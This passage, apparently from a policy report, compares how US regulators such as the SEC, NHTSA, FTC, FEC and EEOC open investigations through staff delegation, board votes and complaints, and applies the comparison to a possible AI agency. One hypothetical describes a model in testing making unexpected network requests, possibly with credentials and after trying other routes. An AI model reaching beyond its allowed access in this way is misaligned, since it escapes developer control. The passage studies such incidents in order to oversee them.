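| 2006 | 255 | Commissioners |
| 2007 | 229 | Commissioners |
| 2008 | 233 | Commissioners |
| 2009 | 496 | Commissioners until August 11, then the director |
| 2012 | About 478 | Director and senior officers |
| 2013 | 574 | Director and senior officers |

Most of the increase in formal orders came before the delegation took effect, and the commissioners approved those additional orders themselves. Khuzami said in a speech that the division had obtained 118 percent more formal orders since late January 2009 than in roughly the same months of 2008, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Bulks Up Enforcement* (2009). The legal news site Mondaq dates the speech to August 5, six days before the delegation began.

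The SEC had several reasons to grant staff subpoena power more often. The financial crisis and the Madoff scandal had embarrassed it, Schapiro wanted more enforcement, and she had already made voting faster. The number of new investigations rose by only about 10 percent in the same months, so the main change was that staff got subpoena power in a much larger share of their cases. Delegation may have kept the number of cases with subpoena power high after the crisis faded, which would still be an important effect, but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of the larger budgets that followed.

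A formal order is also not evidence that an investigation was any good. In fiscal 2013, when orders rose by a fifth, the SEC brought 7 percent fewer enforcement actions than the year before. Over a longer period, orders and enforcement actions moved together. Morrison Foerster calculates that the SEC brought an average of about 610 actions a year in the decade before delegation and 769 in the decade after, but warns that budgets and staff numbers also grew.

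The evidence for the changes of 2017 and 2025 is weaker because the SEC's headline results count enforcement actions, not formal orders. The agency filed 583 actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). Disclosure Insight, a private research firm, tracks public companies it has confirmed are under SEC investigations they have not disclosed. *Since Trump’s Return, Undisclosed SEC Investigations Tracked by Disclosure Insight Are Down* (Gavin, 2026) reports that the number of such companies fell from 119 early in Trump's second term to 30 in October 2026, the lowest in the firm's 26 years.

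That is roughly what one would expect if commissioners were approving fewer investigations. But *SEC Focused On Fraud As Actions Markedly Declined In 2025* (Hodgkins, Abecassis and Minor, 2025) points out that the SEC had also lost about a fifth of its workforce in a year. The agency's explanation is that the previous leadership rushed cases out before the inauguration, and that the fraud cases it now prefers can take two years or more to produce results (SEC, 2026). Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement Trends in the First Six Months* counts the loss of delegation as one of several causes, which seems right, though nobody outside the agency can say how much it contributed.

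A better test would require data on how many orders the staff requested, how many the commissioners refused, and how long each decision took. An AI agency could publish those figures every year without naming any company, but nobody could count the requests that staff decided not to write.

### From complaint to recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. Staff in its Office of Defects Investigation look for defects that make a vehicle unreasonably dangerous. Their work is closer to a safety inquiry than the SEC's is, because a manufacturer may have to recall a car even if it met every specific standard when it was sold.

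The office starts with data. Drivers send in complaints, and manufacturers must regularly report deaths, injuries and warranty claims under a law that Congress passed in 2000 after a series of deadly tire failures. Since June 2021 a standing order has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. (Members of the public can petition for an investigation too.)

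If staff see a possible pattern, the office can open a preliminary evaluation. Staff usually demand information from the manufacturer, such as crash records, design changes and complaints it has received, and try to work out how common and how dangerous the problem is. They then either close the case or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, in which they may test vehicles, inspect parts and compare the vehicle with similar models. If they conclude there is a defect, they ask for a recall, and the agency can order one if the manufacturer refuses. Most manufacturers recall the vehicles before the agency orders them to.

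NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot went through all these steps. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The office opened a preliminary evaluation in August 2021 after identifying eleven crashes in which Teslas had hit parked fire engines or other vehicles at emergency scenes.

| Step | Traditional target | Time taken for Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
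| Preliminary evaluation | About four months | Ten months, August 2021 to June 2022 |
| Engineering analysis | About a year | Over 22 months, June 2022 to April 2024 |

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and controls, though it did not agree with the agency's analysis. When the office closed the case the following April, it had found at least thirteen fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system had probably played a part. It also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued.

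The delay was not unusual. In 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the office was failing to meet its own targets for finishing investigations. Staff could open the Autopilot case without a commission vote, but that did not shorten the engineering work. Tesla also kept updating the software while staff studied it, as an AI developer would probably do with a model.

The standing order on crash reports has helped the office start cases. In October 2024 the office opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, based on four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The crashes happened in different places and months, so a local police department would have been unlikely to connect them.

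### Quiet decisions

Letting staff decide is faster and makes use of their expertise, but it may be just as valuable that staff can close weak cases quietly. In fiscal 2025 the SEC closed 1,095 matters after investigating possible violations. If it had publicly announced each investigation, as Florida did with OpenAI, many companies would have been harmed needlessly. Staff can also look into a doubtful tip more readily when being wrong won't embarrass anyone.

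When staff close an investigation without publishing their reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the case was weak or someone suppressed a strong one. The SEC doesn't publish its closing memos, and even its commissioners' votes are hard to follow. The SEC's *Commission Votes* explains that the agency generally posts votes taken before the end of a matter only when the matter is final. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes a summary when it opens a defect investigation and another when it closes one. An AI agency could keep the opening confidential, to protect the company and the evidence, and publish a summary of its reasons a fixed time after closing. It would have to withhold any parts that described a security weakness someone could still exploit.

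A former commissioner told GAO that the enforcement division worked at the commissioners' direction and was not an independent entity. This is a fair point, because the president appoints commissioners and the Senate confirms them, while an associate director can issue a subpoena that costs a company millions of dollars in legal fees without having faced any such vote. But Steven Peikin, a former co-director of the division, criticized the 2025 change. The law firm blog Cooley PubCo quotes him calling it "a huge waste of commission resources" for commissioners to focus on formal orders.

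Requiring the commissioners' approval may not spare companies much work. In *SEC's New Barrier to Formal Investigation Orders May Slow Pace*, Paul and Akapo expect investigations to stay informal for longer while staff collect enough facts to persuade the commissioners. Companies would then answer more "voluntary" requests, which the commissioners have not voted on. Hodgman told Bloomberg Government that her teams had run whole investigations without a formal order.

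Without subpoenas, investigators also depend heavily on the target for evidence. Wadhwa and colleagues note that staff generally can't get bank records or an auditor's documents without a subpoena. Some people are willing to help but can't legally do so until they receive one, and in 2009 Mondaq described cases that stalled for months for this reason. An AI investigator would have the same difficulty with cloud providers, contractors and outside evaluators such as METR, which may have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer.

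Investigators can't subpoena data that nobody collected. In the Autopilot case, NHTSA found that Tesla did not know about every crash involving the system, because its cars mostly sent back data when an airbag or similar device had deployed. NHTSA noted that airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. If a frontier developer kept few logs of its internal tests, investigators would face a similar gap, and they might not learn of it until after they had opened the case.

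The best compromise for AI is probably close to what the SEC had before 2025. Senior staff would issue subpoenas, tell the agency's leaders at once, and go ahead unless the leaders stopped them in writing within a few days. The leaders would keep control over priorities, but they would have to put their names to a decision to block a case. (The FTC's commissioners give up some control in a different way, through omnibus resolutions that authorize demands on a whole subject in advance.)

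### Noticing a case at all

All this assumes that the staff can recognize a problem. In 2007 an employee at NHTSA proposed investigating why airbags had failed to inflate in crashes of the Chevrolet Cobalt and a similar General Motors car. A panel of colleagues looked at the data, saw no clear trend and declined. The agency already had a report from a Wisconsin state trooper that pointed to the cause, an ignition switch that could slip out of position while someone was driving and cut power to the airbags. NHTSA's staff missed the connection because they did not properly understand how the airbags worked. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

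The staff had the relevant document and the authority to open an investigation, and a colleague wanted to go ahead, but they lacked the engineering knowledge to see why the document was important. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found further weaknesses, including that employees who interpreted statistical tests of manufacturers' data had no training in statistics.

An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a developer reports that a model in testing "made unexpected network requests" and that engineers fixed a configuration error. A lawyer might reasonably file this as a minor fault. A security engineer would ask where the requests went, what credentials the model used and whether it had tried other routes first. Someone who has trained such models would ask whether earlier versions behaved the same way, and whether the developer had changed the model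 or only the test environment. The answers could show that the incident was much more serious than the report suggested.

The agency would therefore need at least a few security engineers, machine learning researchers and statisticians reading incident reports from the start. Letting lawyers open a case and then call in an expert would not be enough. The technical staff would also need secure computers for rerunning a developer's tests, legal access to the model, and a shared database for comparing incidents across companies. The database may be the cheapest of these, and also the most useful because two "configuration errors" at different developers could have the same cause.

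Hiring these people would be difficult, since frontier developers pay far more than governments, and some recruits will have worked for the companies they investigate. Keeping a balance of skills can also be hard. According to GAO, the SEC's enforcement staff had shrunk 4.4 percent from its peak by fiscal 2008, while the number of front-line investigative attorneys had fallen 11.5 percent from its own peak. The remaining attorneys complained that they couldn't get specialist help, and managers admitted that some worthwhile leads went unpursued.

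The SEC has recently hired technologists and data specialists, according to its fiscal 2026 results (SEC (2026)), although Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division* reports that the agency lost hundreds of enforcement employees over two years. The SEC also has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics ("super intelligence" is the federal government's current name for AI). WilmerHale expects the office to spot anomalies earlier and review documents faster.

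An AI agency would surely want similar tools, since a single incident can produce more logs than its staff could read. But the best models may come from the company under investigation or one of its competitors. The agency would need to run them on its own computers so that their developer couldn't see what investigators were asking. It would also need people to check a sample of the logs the models had marked as unimportant.

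## Decision by board vote

At many agencies, staff need their leaders' votes before they can demand records. The SEC reinstated this requirement in 2025. American commissions typically have five members, and the law usually allows no more than three from one party. The hope is that several people with different politics are less likely than a single official to start an inquiry for a bad reason. How well this works depends on how many votes an inquiry needs and what happens when seats are empty.

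### Votes to start and votes to stop

If a board has *n* members and needs *k* votes to open an inquiry, then *n* − *k* + 1 members can block one by withholding their votes. On a five-member board, blocking an inquiry takes three members if opening it requires three votes, and four if it requires two.

The table is based on the assumptions that a full board of five has three members from one party and two from the other, that a full board of six has three from each, and that the required number of votes stays the same when seats are empty.

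| Votes needed | Members needed to block | What one party can do alone | With two seats empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Three | The majority party can start or stop any inquiry; the minority party can do neither | Any one of the three remaining members can block |
| Four of six | Three | Either party can stop an inquiry; neither can start one | Any one of the four remaining members can block |
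| Any two of five | Four | Either party can start an inquiry; neither can stop one | Any two of the three remaining members can start one; two can also block |
| Any one of five | Five | Any member of either party can start an inquiry; neither party can stop one | Each remaining member can still start one |

When a board decides by simple majority, a president whose party holds most of the seats doesn't need the other party's votes. The minority members can argue and publish a dissent, but they can't protect a critic of the administration from being investigated or force an investigation of one of its allies. If the board has six members, split evenly between the parties, and requires four votes, either party can block an investigation but neither can open one alone.

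Few agencies let any two members open an inquiry, but the Supreme Court uses a similar rule to choose its cases. Four of the nine justices can agree to hear an appeal, although it normally takes five to decide it. The same reasoning applies fairly well to investigations, since opening one is a much smaller step than finding that a company broke the law.

Where the law requires a fixed number of votes, an empty seat has the same effect as a vote against. The FTC instead adjusts the number under a 2005 rule, which defines a quorum as a majority of the commissioners who are in office and not recused, and lets a majority of those taking part decide. The FTC's *Quorums* (2005) explains that the change lets the agency act in more situations while preventing a tiny, unrepresentative group from acting in its name.

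With three commissioners in office, two can therefore authorize an inquiry. With two in office and one recused, the other can apparently authorize it alone, so a single official makes the board's decision. Kelley Drye's *Can A Single FTC Commissioner Constitute A Quorum?* (2018) discusses when a commission stops being a commission. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed two votes to bind the five-member Commission. According to Justia, two commissioners had resigned and a new one had declined to take part, leaving only three to participate.

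Under majority rule, a tied vote blocks an investigation. If one seat on a five-member board is empty and the other four are split evenly between two parties, either party has a veto. Congress set a lower threshold for the six-member International Trade Commission, which investigates unfair imports, among other things. Half of the votes cast are enough to open an investigation there. A drafter who worries more about neglect than overreach could copy that rule.

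### Omnibus resolutions at the FTC

Congress wrote the FTC's voting requirement into law in 1980. Under Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a commissioner must sign every subpoena or demand for information under a Commission resolution, and the Commission can't delegate the signing. In 2009 the SEC gave subpoena power to its enforcement director, which this law would not allow the FTC to do.

The statute doesn't limit how broad a resolution can be, but some are narrow. In September 2025 the FTC's three commissioners authorized demands for a study of AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner. Their *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information* lists what the agency wanted to learn, including how companies make money from users' attention and how they test for harm to children. When they voted, the commissioners knew roughly which companies would receive demands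 and why.

In an omnibus resolution, the board approves investigations into a whole subject in advance, often for ten years. Staff who want a company's records then only have to show that their investigation fits the subject. They draft a demand, and the agency's secretary assigns it to a commissioner, usually by rotation or availability, as the FTC explained in 2021. If that commissioner signs, the demand goes out without a vote by the others.

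The FTC had used these resolutions for years, but in 2021 it greatly expanded their use. The Commission adopted seven in July and eight more in September, each time with three Democrats in favor and two Republicans against. They covered subjects including technology platforms, algorithms, healthcare, products for children and monopolization. According to the FTC, its new chair, Lina Khan, argued that they would cut delays and relieve overworked staff during a merger boom. In 2022 the Commission added resolutions on mergers, collusion and car rentals, again by three votes to two, and it called case-by-case authorization "an unnecessary and time-consuming barrier".

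*Dissenting Statement of Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* (2021) objected that Congress had given the power to the Commission, not to one commissioner or the staff. The two commissioners thought the resolutions would hardly make investigations more effective and would make mistakes, cost overruns and politically motivated decisions more likely. Khan and her colleague Rebecca Slaughter had pointed out that 56 omnibus resolutions were already in force when Khan arrived. The dissenters replied that the older resolutions were generally narrower and that nearly all concerned consumer protection, where investigations tend to cost companies less than antitrust cases do.

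They also said that approval from the chair, or from a commissioner the chair picked, was now enough. That is hard to reconcile with assignment by rotation, which would sometimes give a dissenter a demand to sign. But the statute requires only one signature, so a commissioner who refused could not stop a colleague from signing.

The lawyers Gordon and Megaris (2021), in *Chairwoman Khan Driving the Omnibus*, concluded that the Republican commissioners had lost any say in whom the FTC investigated. Commissioners can hardly write useful dissents about demands they can't see, and Gordon and Megaris mention that Commissioner Wilson had recently asked a company for a copy of the FTC's request to it because she couldn't get one inside the agency.

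The FTC's 2021 resolutions were due to expire in 2031, long after the Democratic majority that adopted them had gone. By 2025 Republicans controlled the commission and could use the resolutions just as freely unless they rescinded them, so the Democrats had removed a check that their own party might soon have wanted.

### The AI resolution and the 2026 probe

In November 2023 the FTC voted three to none to adopt an omnibus resolution on artificial intelligence. All three commissioners were Democrats and both Republican seats were empty, so the vote did not show agreement between the parties. The resolution covers investigations of products and services that use AI, or are said to be made with it or to detect it. The FTC said the resolution would last ten years and the Commission would keep the authority to decide when to issue demands, though in practice one commissioner's signature on a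 demand is enough to satisfy the statute.

The FTC doesn't appear to have rescinded the resolution. It would most likely have done so after the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which directed the agency to review every investigation begun under the previous administration for theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". The plan also ordered a review of past orders, decrees and injunctions, as DiResta (2026) recounts in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. That instruction does not mention resolutions, which impose nothing on a company until someone uses them.

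It isn't publicly known whether the FTC relied on the AI resolution for its October 2026 demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined further comment, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and Curi's report on their contents doesn't name a resolution. The companies presumably know, because the FTC normally attaches the resolution to its demands. If either company formally asks the Commission to cancel its demand, the public may find out too.

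The AI resolution would cover most of what the agency requested, such as marketing materials and privacy policies for consumer chatbots. It applies less clearly to the Hugging Face intrusion, because a model still in testing isn't obviously a product or service. The commissioners could instead have passed a resolution written for this probe. That would have taken at most a few votes, so the existence of the omnibus resolution probably doesn't explain why the agency needed about three months to send its demands.

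### The Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the federal laws on campaign money. Congress created it after the Watergate scandal and gave it six members, at most three from one party, so that neither party could use the agency against the other. After a complaint, its lawyers recommend whether to proceed, and the commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. Opening an investigation takes four votes, as the campaign finance group Issue One notes in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*.

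For about three decades, at least four commissioners usually voted the same way. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found deadlocks in about 13 percent of the enforcement cases it examined from 2008 and 2009. In a report published when she left in 2017, Ann Ravel, a Democratic commissioner, calculated that commissioners had deadlocked on 30 percent of substantive enforcement votes in 2016, up from 2.9 percent in 2006. Her figures aren't directly comparable with the research service's, because she counted votes and it counted cases. The voting rule was the same in 2006 and 2016, but Republican commissioners had become much more skeptical of campaign finance regulation, and the rule let three of them block enforcement.

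A deadlock can serve a legitimate purpose. If three commissioners sincerely believe that the law doesn't cover a political group's spending, the rule protects that group from an expensive investigation. But an outsider who sees only the three-to-three vote can't tell whether the commissioners held that belief or were protecting their party's allies.

Campaign finance law lets complainants challenge an agency's decision not to act more easily than most people can under *Heckler*. They can sue the FEC for dismissing a complaint, and since the 1980s the federal appeals court in Washington has allowed these suits when the commissioners deadlock. The commissioners who voted against proceeding must explain why, and the court treats their explanation as the agency's. This gives judges a written reason they can test, which is close to what Justice Marshall wanted.

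Later decisions weakened the arrangement. In 2018 a panel of the same court held that it could not review a deadlocked dismissal when the commissioners who blocked the case had relied on prosecutorial discretion, meaning their judgment about whether a case was worth pursuing. In 2021 another panel applied that rule to a dismissal that the commissioners had explained in a long legal analysis, which mentioned discretion only briefly. Under those rulings, commissioners who blocked an investigation could also prevent judicial review by adding a phrase about discretion to their explanation. An AI statute that relied on written reasons would need to say that judges may review them even when they mention discretion.

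Some Democratic commissioners responded by declining to close deadlocked cases. Closing a case at the FEC also takes four votes, so either side can block it by withholding its votes. The commissioners hoped that judges would conclude that the agency had failed to act and let complainants sue the alleged violators directly.

Vacancies have done more damage to the FEC than deadlocks. At the end of April 2025 it fell below the four members it needs to open investigations, after two Republicans resigned and President Trump fired a Democrat, Ellen Weintraub. Another Republican left that autumn, so only two Democrats remained. The agency still processed campaign finance reports and flagged missing data, but it couldn't act on suspected violations. The 2026 elections are likely to be the most expensive on record, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator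 can't enforce*.

Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting by December 2026. About a third of them were approaching the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. For those cases, delay could have the same result as a vote to drop them.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. A Senate committee did not advance them until December 1, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026), and the full Senate was due to vote on December 7. Republicans had reason to hurry because Democrats were about to take control of the chamber. Former Republican commissioners warned that Democrats could then block the nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm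 Trump's Nominees*, 2026).

If both nominees were confirmed, the FEC would have four members, two from each party. Every investigation would then need a unanimous vote, so any one commissioner could stop it.

### A charge from one commissioner

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, doesn't need a vote of its commissioners to open an investigation. Most of its investigations begin when a worker files a charge against an employer. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, any one of its five commissioners may also file a charge, in writing and under oath, and the agency must then investigate.

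In *EEOC v. Shell Oil* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a commissioner who files a charge alleging a pattern of discrimination should identify, as far as possible, the groups harmed, the kinds of jobs affected, the methods used and the period. A court won't enforce a subpoena without a valid charge, but the commissioner doesn't have to prove anything first.

Commissioners rarely use the power. The EEOC reported three such charges in fiscal 2021 and 29 in fiscal 2022, when workers filed more than 73,000 of their own. The number is probably low because commissioners usually have enough complaints from workers to choose from, and because each charge has a commissioner's name on it.

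In May 2024 Andrea Lucas, then one of two Republicans on the EEOC's Democratic-majority board, filed a charge alleging that Nike's diversity programs discriminated against white workers. No worker had to complain, because Lucas could draw on what Nike had published about its hiring goals. In February 2026, when Lucas was chair, the agency asked a federal court to enforce a subpoena for records going back to 2018. Nike called this a surprising escalation and said it had already turned over thousands of pages. Such court actions are uncommon. The law firm Littler counted at least a dozen in fiscal 2026.

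Lucas's supporters can say that the rule worked as intended, because the majority couldn't stop a commissioner in the minority from pursuing a possible violation that it had little interest in. Her critics can say that one official with a strong political agenda imposed years of legal work on a company without persuading any colleague. Both descriptions seem accurate. The case is relevant to AI because a commissioner could just as easily base a charge on a developer's published account of an incident, whether to learn what happened or to punish a company the commissioner disliked.

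Opening an investigation also doesn't ensure that anyone works on it. In January 2025 Trump fired two of the EEOC's three Democrats, and by July 2026 the board had two Republicans, one Democrat and two empty seats (Olson and Savage, 2026, *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*). The remaining Democrat could still file a charge, which a lone dissenter at most agencies could not do. But *The EEOC Is Failing Workers While Hunting for Discrimination Claims* (Covert, 2026), an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, reported that investigators were rapidly closing workers' claims so they could search for the cases Lucas most wanted. If the chair directs the staff, a colleague's charge may have to wait. A law that lets individual members open inquiries should probably also reserve some staff time for those inquiries.

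### What companies and the public get from a vote

The best argument for a board vote is that staff must make their case to commissioners who may disagree. Staff have to write down why they need the records, and a commissioner can ask why a demand covers eight years when two would be enough. This scrutiny matters more as demands get larger.

Votes can also leave a public record. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, and barred it from offering a service for generating customer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then in the minority, dissented, arguing that a tool isn't illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the Commission set the order aside and relied on his dissent, as DiResta describes. These votes concerned a settlement. The FTC doesn't usually publish votes on individual investigations while they are under way,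 but an AI agency could release such votes and any dissents once an investigation had closed.

The benefits of a board vote shrink if all the members agree. In May 2025 the FTC sent a demand to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had said before he took that post that the agency ought to investigate NewsGuard. By then, all the sitting commissioners were Republicans, because the president had dismissed the two Democrats.

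The FTC's demand to NewsGuard had 31 numbered requests, including one for all documents about its ratings. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) says that the company produced more than 40,000 pages and that its legal costs exceeded 28 percent of its revenue from the services under investigation. These figures are NewsGuard's own, and the petition argues that the FTC was retaliating against its journalism. Still, requiring Commission approval evidently didn't keep the demand small. NewsGuard also had to petition the same commissioners, because under the statute such objections go to them before any court hears the matter.

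Two Democrats on a full board could not have blocked the demand if the three Republicans supported it. But they could have explained publicly what was wrong with it, which might have helped NewsGuard in court.

But voting takes time. The SEC attorney in a suspected Ponzi scheme case waited five months for approval. A similar delay might do more harm to an AI investigation, because a developer can retrain a model or delete temporary logs within days. A preservation letter helps, but investigators can send one only to companies they already suspect.

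Voting also means that more people know about an inquiry before its target does. Evidence that this causes leaks is thin. Curi learned the length and subject of the FTC's AI demands within a day from an unnamed person familiar with them, but that person could have worked for one of the companies. Commissioners and their aides should perhaps worry more about someone warning the company before a demand goes out than about a news story afterward.

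### Matching the rule to the error

Suppose that all seats are full and that each member has a 60 percent chance of supporting a justified inquiry and a 20 percent chance of supporting an unjustified one. These percentages are invented to illustrate the trade-off between the two errors. The table gives the chance that the board opens each kind of inquiry, first if members decide independently and then if each party votes as a bloc.

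| Votes needed | Needed inquiry, independent members | Unjustified inquiry, independent members | Needed inquiry, party blocs | Unjustified inquiry, party blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 68% | 6% | 60% | 20% |
| Four of six | 54% | 2% | 36% | 4% |
| Any two of five | 91% | 26% | 84% | 36% |
| Any one of five | 99% | 67% | 84% | 36% |

The four-vote rule protects best against badly motivated inquiries but worst against neglect. When parties vote as blocs, a board using this rule fails to open almost two-thirds of the needed inquiries. If any one member can open an inquiry and members decide independently, the board misses almost none of the needed inquiries, but it also opens most of the unjustified ones.

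A simple majority does well at both tasks if members think for themselves. If they vote in party blocs, it does no better than a single official, because only the majority party's view counts. It therefore deserves its reputation as the moderate choice only if commissioners sometimes vote against their party. They would presumably be least likely to do so in politically divisive cases, which would probably include an inquiry into a developer with close ties to the White House.

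Requiring two members instead of one protects a company from a lone commissioner with a grudge. It doesn't protect against a party that votes together, so the last two rows match in the columns for party blocs. Even so, the two-member rule looks like the best starting point for AI. It adds little burden and would stop some of the worst proposals. A neglected incident may recur in a more capable model, while a company that receives an unjustified demand can at least challenge it in court.

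An AI agency with a board could also let its staff issue subpoenas unless the board objects. If an objection required a recorded vote by a majority of the board, a deadlock or a missing quorum would no longer stop a case. Any two members could order the staff to open an inquiry they had passed over. A majority could still narrow an excessive demand, but it would have to publish its reasons after the case closed.

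The weak point is that a president could leave the minority's seats empty. If one seat were empty, the minority would lack a second signature, so the law should let a sole minority member act alone. If the minority had no members left, it could not start an inquiry under any of these voting rules.

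## Whistleblowers and complaints that force a review

Even if nobody on an agency's board wants an inquiry, someone outside the agency may be able to force one by filing a complaint, depending on the statute. The SEC can lawfully take no action on an employee's detailed account of wrongdoing, but the Labor Department must investigate a union member's complaint about an election and sometimes must sue.

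### What a complaint obliges an agency to do

The table starts with the weakest duty and ends with the strongest.

| Complaint | What the agency must do | Deadline | Who can review a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip to the SEC | Nothing | None | Nobody |
| Super-complaint to the UK competition regulator | Publish a reasoned response | 90 days | A court, on narrow grounds |
| Defect petition to NHTSA | Grant it, or deny it and publish the reasons | 120 days | In practice, nobody |
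| Worker's complaint to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | Inspect if there are reasonable grounds | "As soon as practicable" | A more senior OSHA official |
| Charge to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | Investigate the charge | None in the statute | The NLRB's general counsel |
| Union election complaint to the Labor Department | Investigate, and sue if it finds probable cause | 60 days | A federal court, on the written reasons |

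To attract informants, the SEC pays people whose original information leads to penalties above $1 million. Under a 2010 law, they receive 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects. In fiscal 2024, it awarded $255 million to 47 people and received almost 25,000 whistleblower tips. Most people who submit a tip never learn what the agency did with it.

In the UK, only consumer groups that the government has designated, such as Citizens Advice and Which?, can make a super-complaint. They must argue that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. In September 2018 Citizens Advice complained that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones. The Competition and Markets Authority replied that December, estimating that customers in five markets were overpaying by about £4 billion a year. The financial regulator later banned the practice in home and motor insurance.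 Groups have used the power only about once a year, and charities that depend on their reputations have good reason not to file weak complaints.

The UK's data protection regulator owes a weaker duty to many more people. It receives roughly 40,000 complaints a year and must investigate each one "to the extent appropriate". In *Delo v Information Commissioner* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the regulator does not have to decide whether every complaint is justified. An agency that takes complaints from anyone probably needs that latitude, but one that takes them only from a few designated groups can give each group a proper answer.

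Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect in a car. If the agency grants the petition, it opens an investigation, and if it refuses, it has to publish its reasons. NHTSA does not always meet its deadline for deciding. In January 2020 it announced that it was reviewing a petition about sudden acceleration in Teslas, which it took about a year to deny. Petitioners who want to challenge a denial in court also get little help from the published reasons. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington applied *Heckler* and declined to review a denial because the law gave judges no standard for deciding which petitions deserved an investigation.

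OSHA, which enforces workplace safety law, has less room to refuse. A worker who signs a written complaint describing a hazard is entitled to an inspection if the agency finds reasonable grounds to believe the hazard exists. If it finds none, it must tell the worker in writing. OSHA will keep the worker's name from the employer on request. If a complaint is unsigned, staff usually ask the employer to look into the problem itself.

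An agency that is legally required to inspect may still not have enough inspectors. From February to October 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, OSHA received 15 percent more complaints than in the same period of 2019 but carried out half as many inspections, according to the Labor Department's inspector general. An AI agency could have a similar problem after a frightening incident, when complaints would rise just as its few technical staff became busy.

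The NLRB handles unfair labor practices, such as firing workers for organizing a union. Anyone may file a charge, and regional staff investigate it. People filed about 21,000 charges in fiscal 2024. Staff typically find merit in between a third and two-fifths of charges, and most of those cases settle. But the NLRB cannot start a case without a charge. Including that restriction in an AI statute would be a serious mistake, because the agency could not investigate an incident known only to people who are afraid to complain.

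### Why a duty to investigate brought a duty to explain

The last row of the table comes from *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), which Rehnquist later had to distinguish in *Heckler*. Walter Bachowski lost a 1973 election for a district office in the United Steelworkers union and complained to the Secretary of Labor. After his staff investigated, the Secretary wrote Bachowski a brief letter saying that a lawsuit was not warranted, with no real explanation.

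The union election statute doesn't mention explanations, but the Supreme Court inferred from the rest of the law that the Secretary had to explain his decision. The law required him to sue in some cases, so a judge had to be able to check whether he had complied, and could do that only with a statement of his grounds and the essential facts behind them. Justice William Brennan added that writing the statement would make the Secretary think more carefully about the decision.

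The Court limited the judge's role. Ordinarily the judge reads the statement and decides whether the reasons are so irrational that the decision is arbitrary. The complainant doesn't get a trial on whether the Secretary got the facts right. The Court did not decide what a judge could do if a Secretary lost and still refused to sue.

This limited review seems about right for AI. A federal judge is poorly placed to decide whether a model's behavior in a test was alarming, but can tell whether an agency ignored the main allegation or relied on a company claim without checking it.

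### Fire alarms, police patrols and who finds the fraud

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, compares two ways Congress can oversee agencies. In what they called police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of what agencies do to look for problems. In fire-alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to notice problems and complain, and steps in when they do. They argued that Congress prefers fire alarms because patrols use up time on agencies that are behaving well, and because politicians get more credit for helping someone who has complained.

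Their subject was Congress's oversight of agencies, but the distinction also works for agencies overseeing companies. A regulator that audits every frontier developer each year is patrolling. The theory assumes that somebody outside the institution can see the problem. That is reasonable for a benefit office that mistreats claimants, but less reasonable for a model that has never left a developer's own computers, so employees have to be able to raise the alarm.

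The best-known study of who exposes wrongdoing in business is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They collected 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, mostly from shareholder lawsuits, and traced who first exposed each one.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| News media | 13% |
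| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any group of professionals in the table, but still only about one in six. Financial rewards seem to have helped. US law lets people sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered, which is often possible in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere, though health care may differ in other ways too.

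The study could only count frauds that had come to light. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors who had strong reasons to look hard for fraud. So most frauds apparently go unreported, even where employees have had legal protection for decades and can sometimes receive a large reward.

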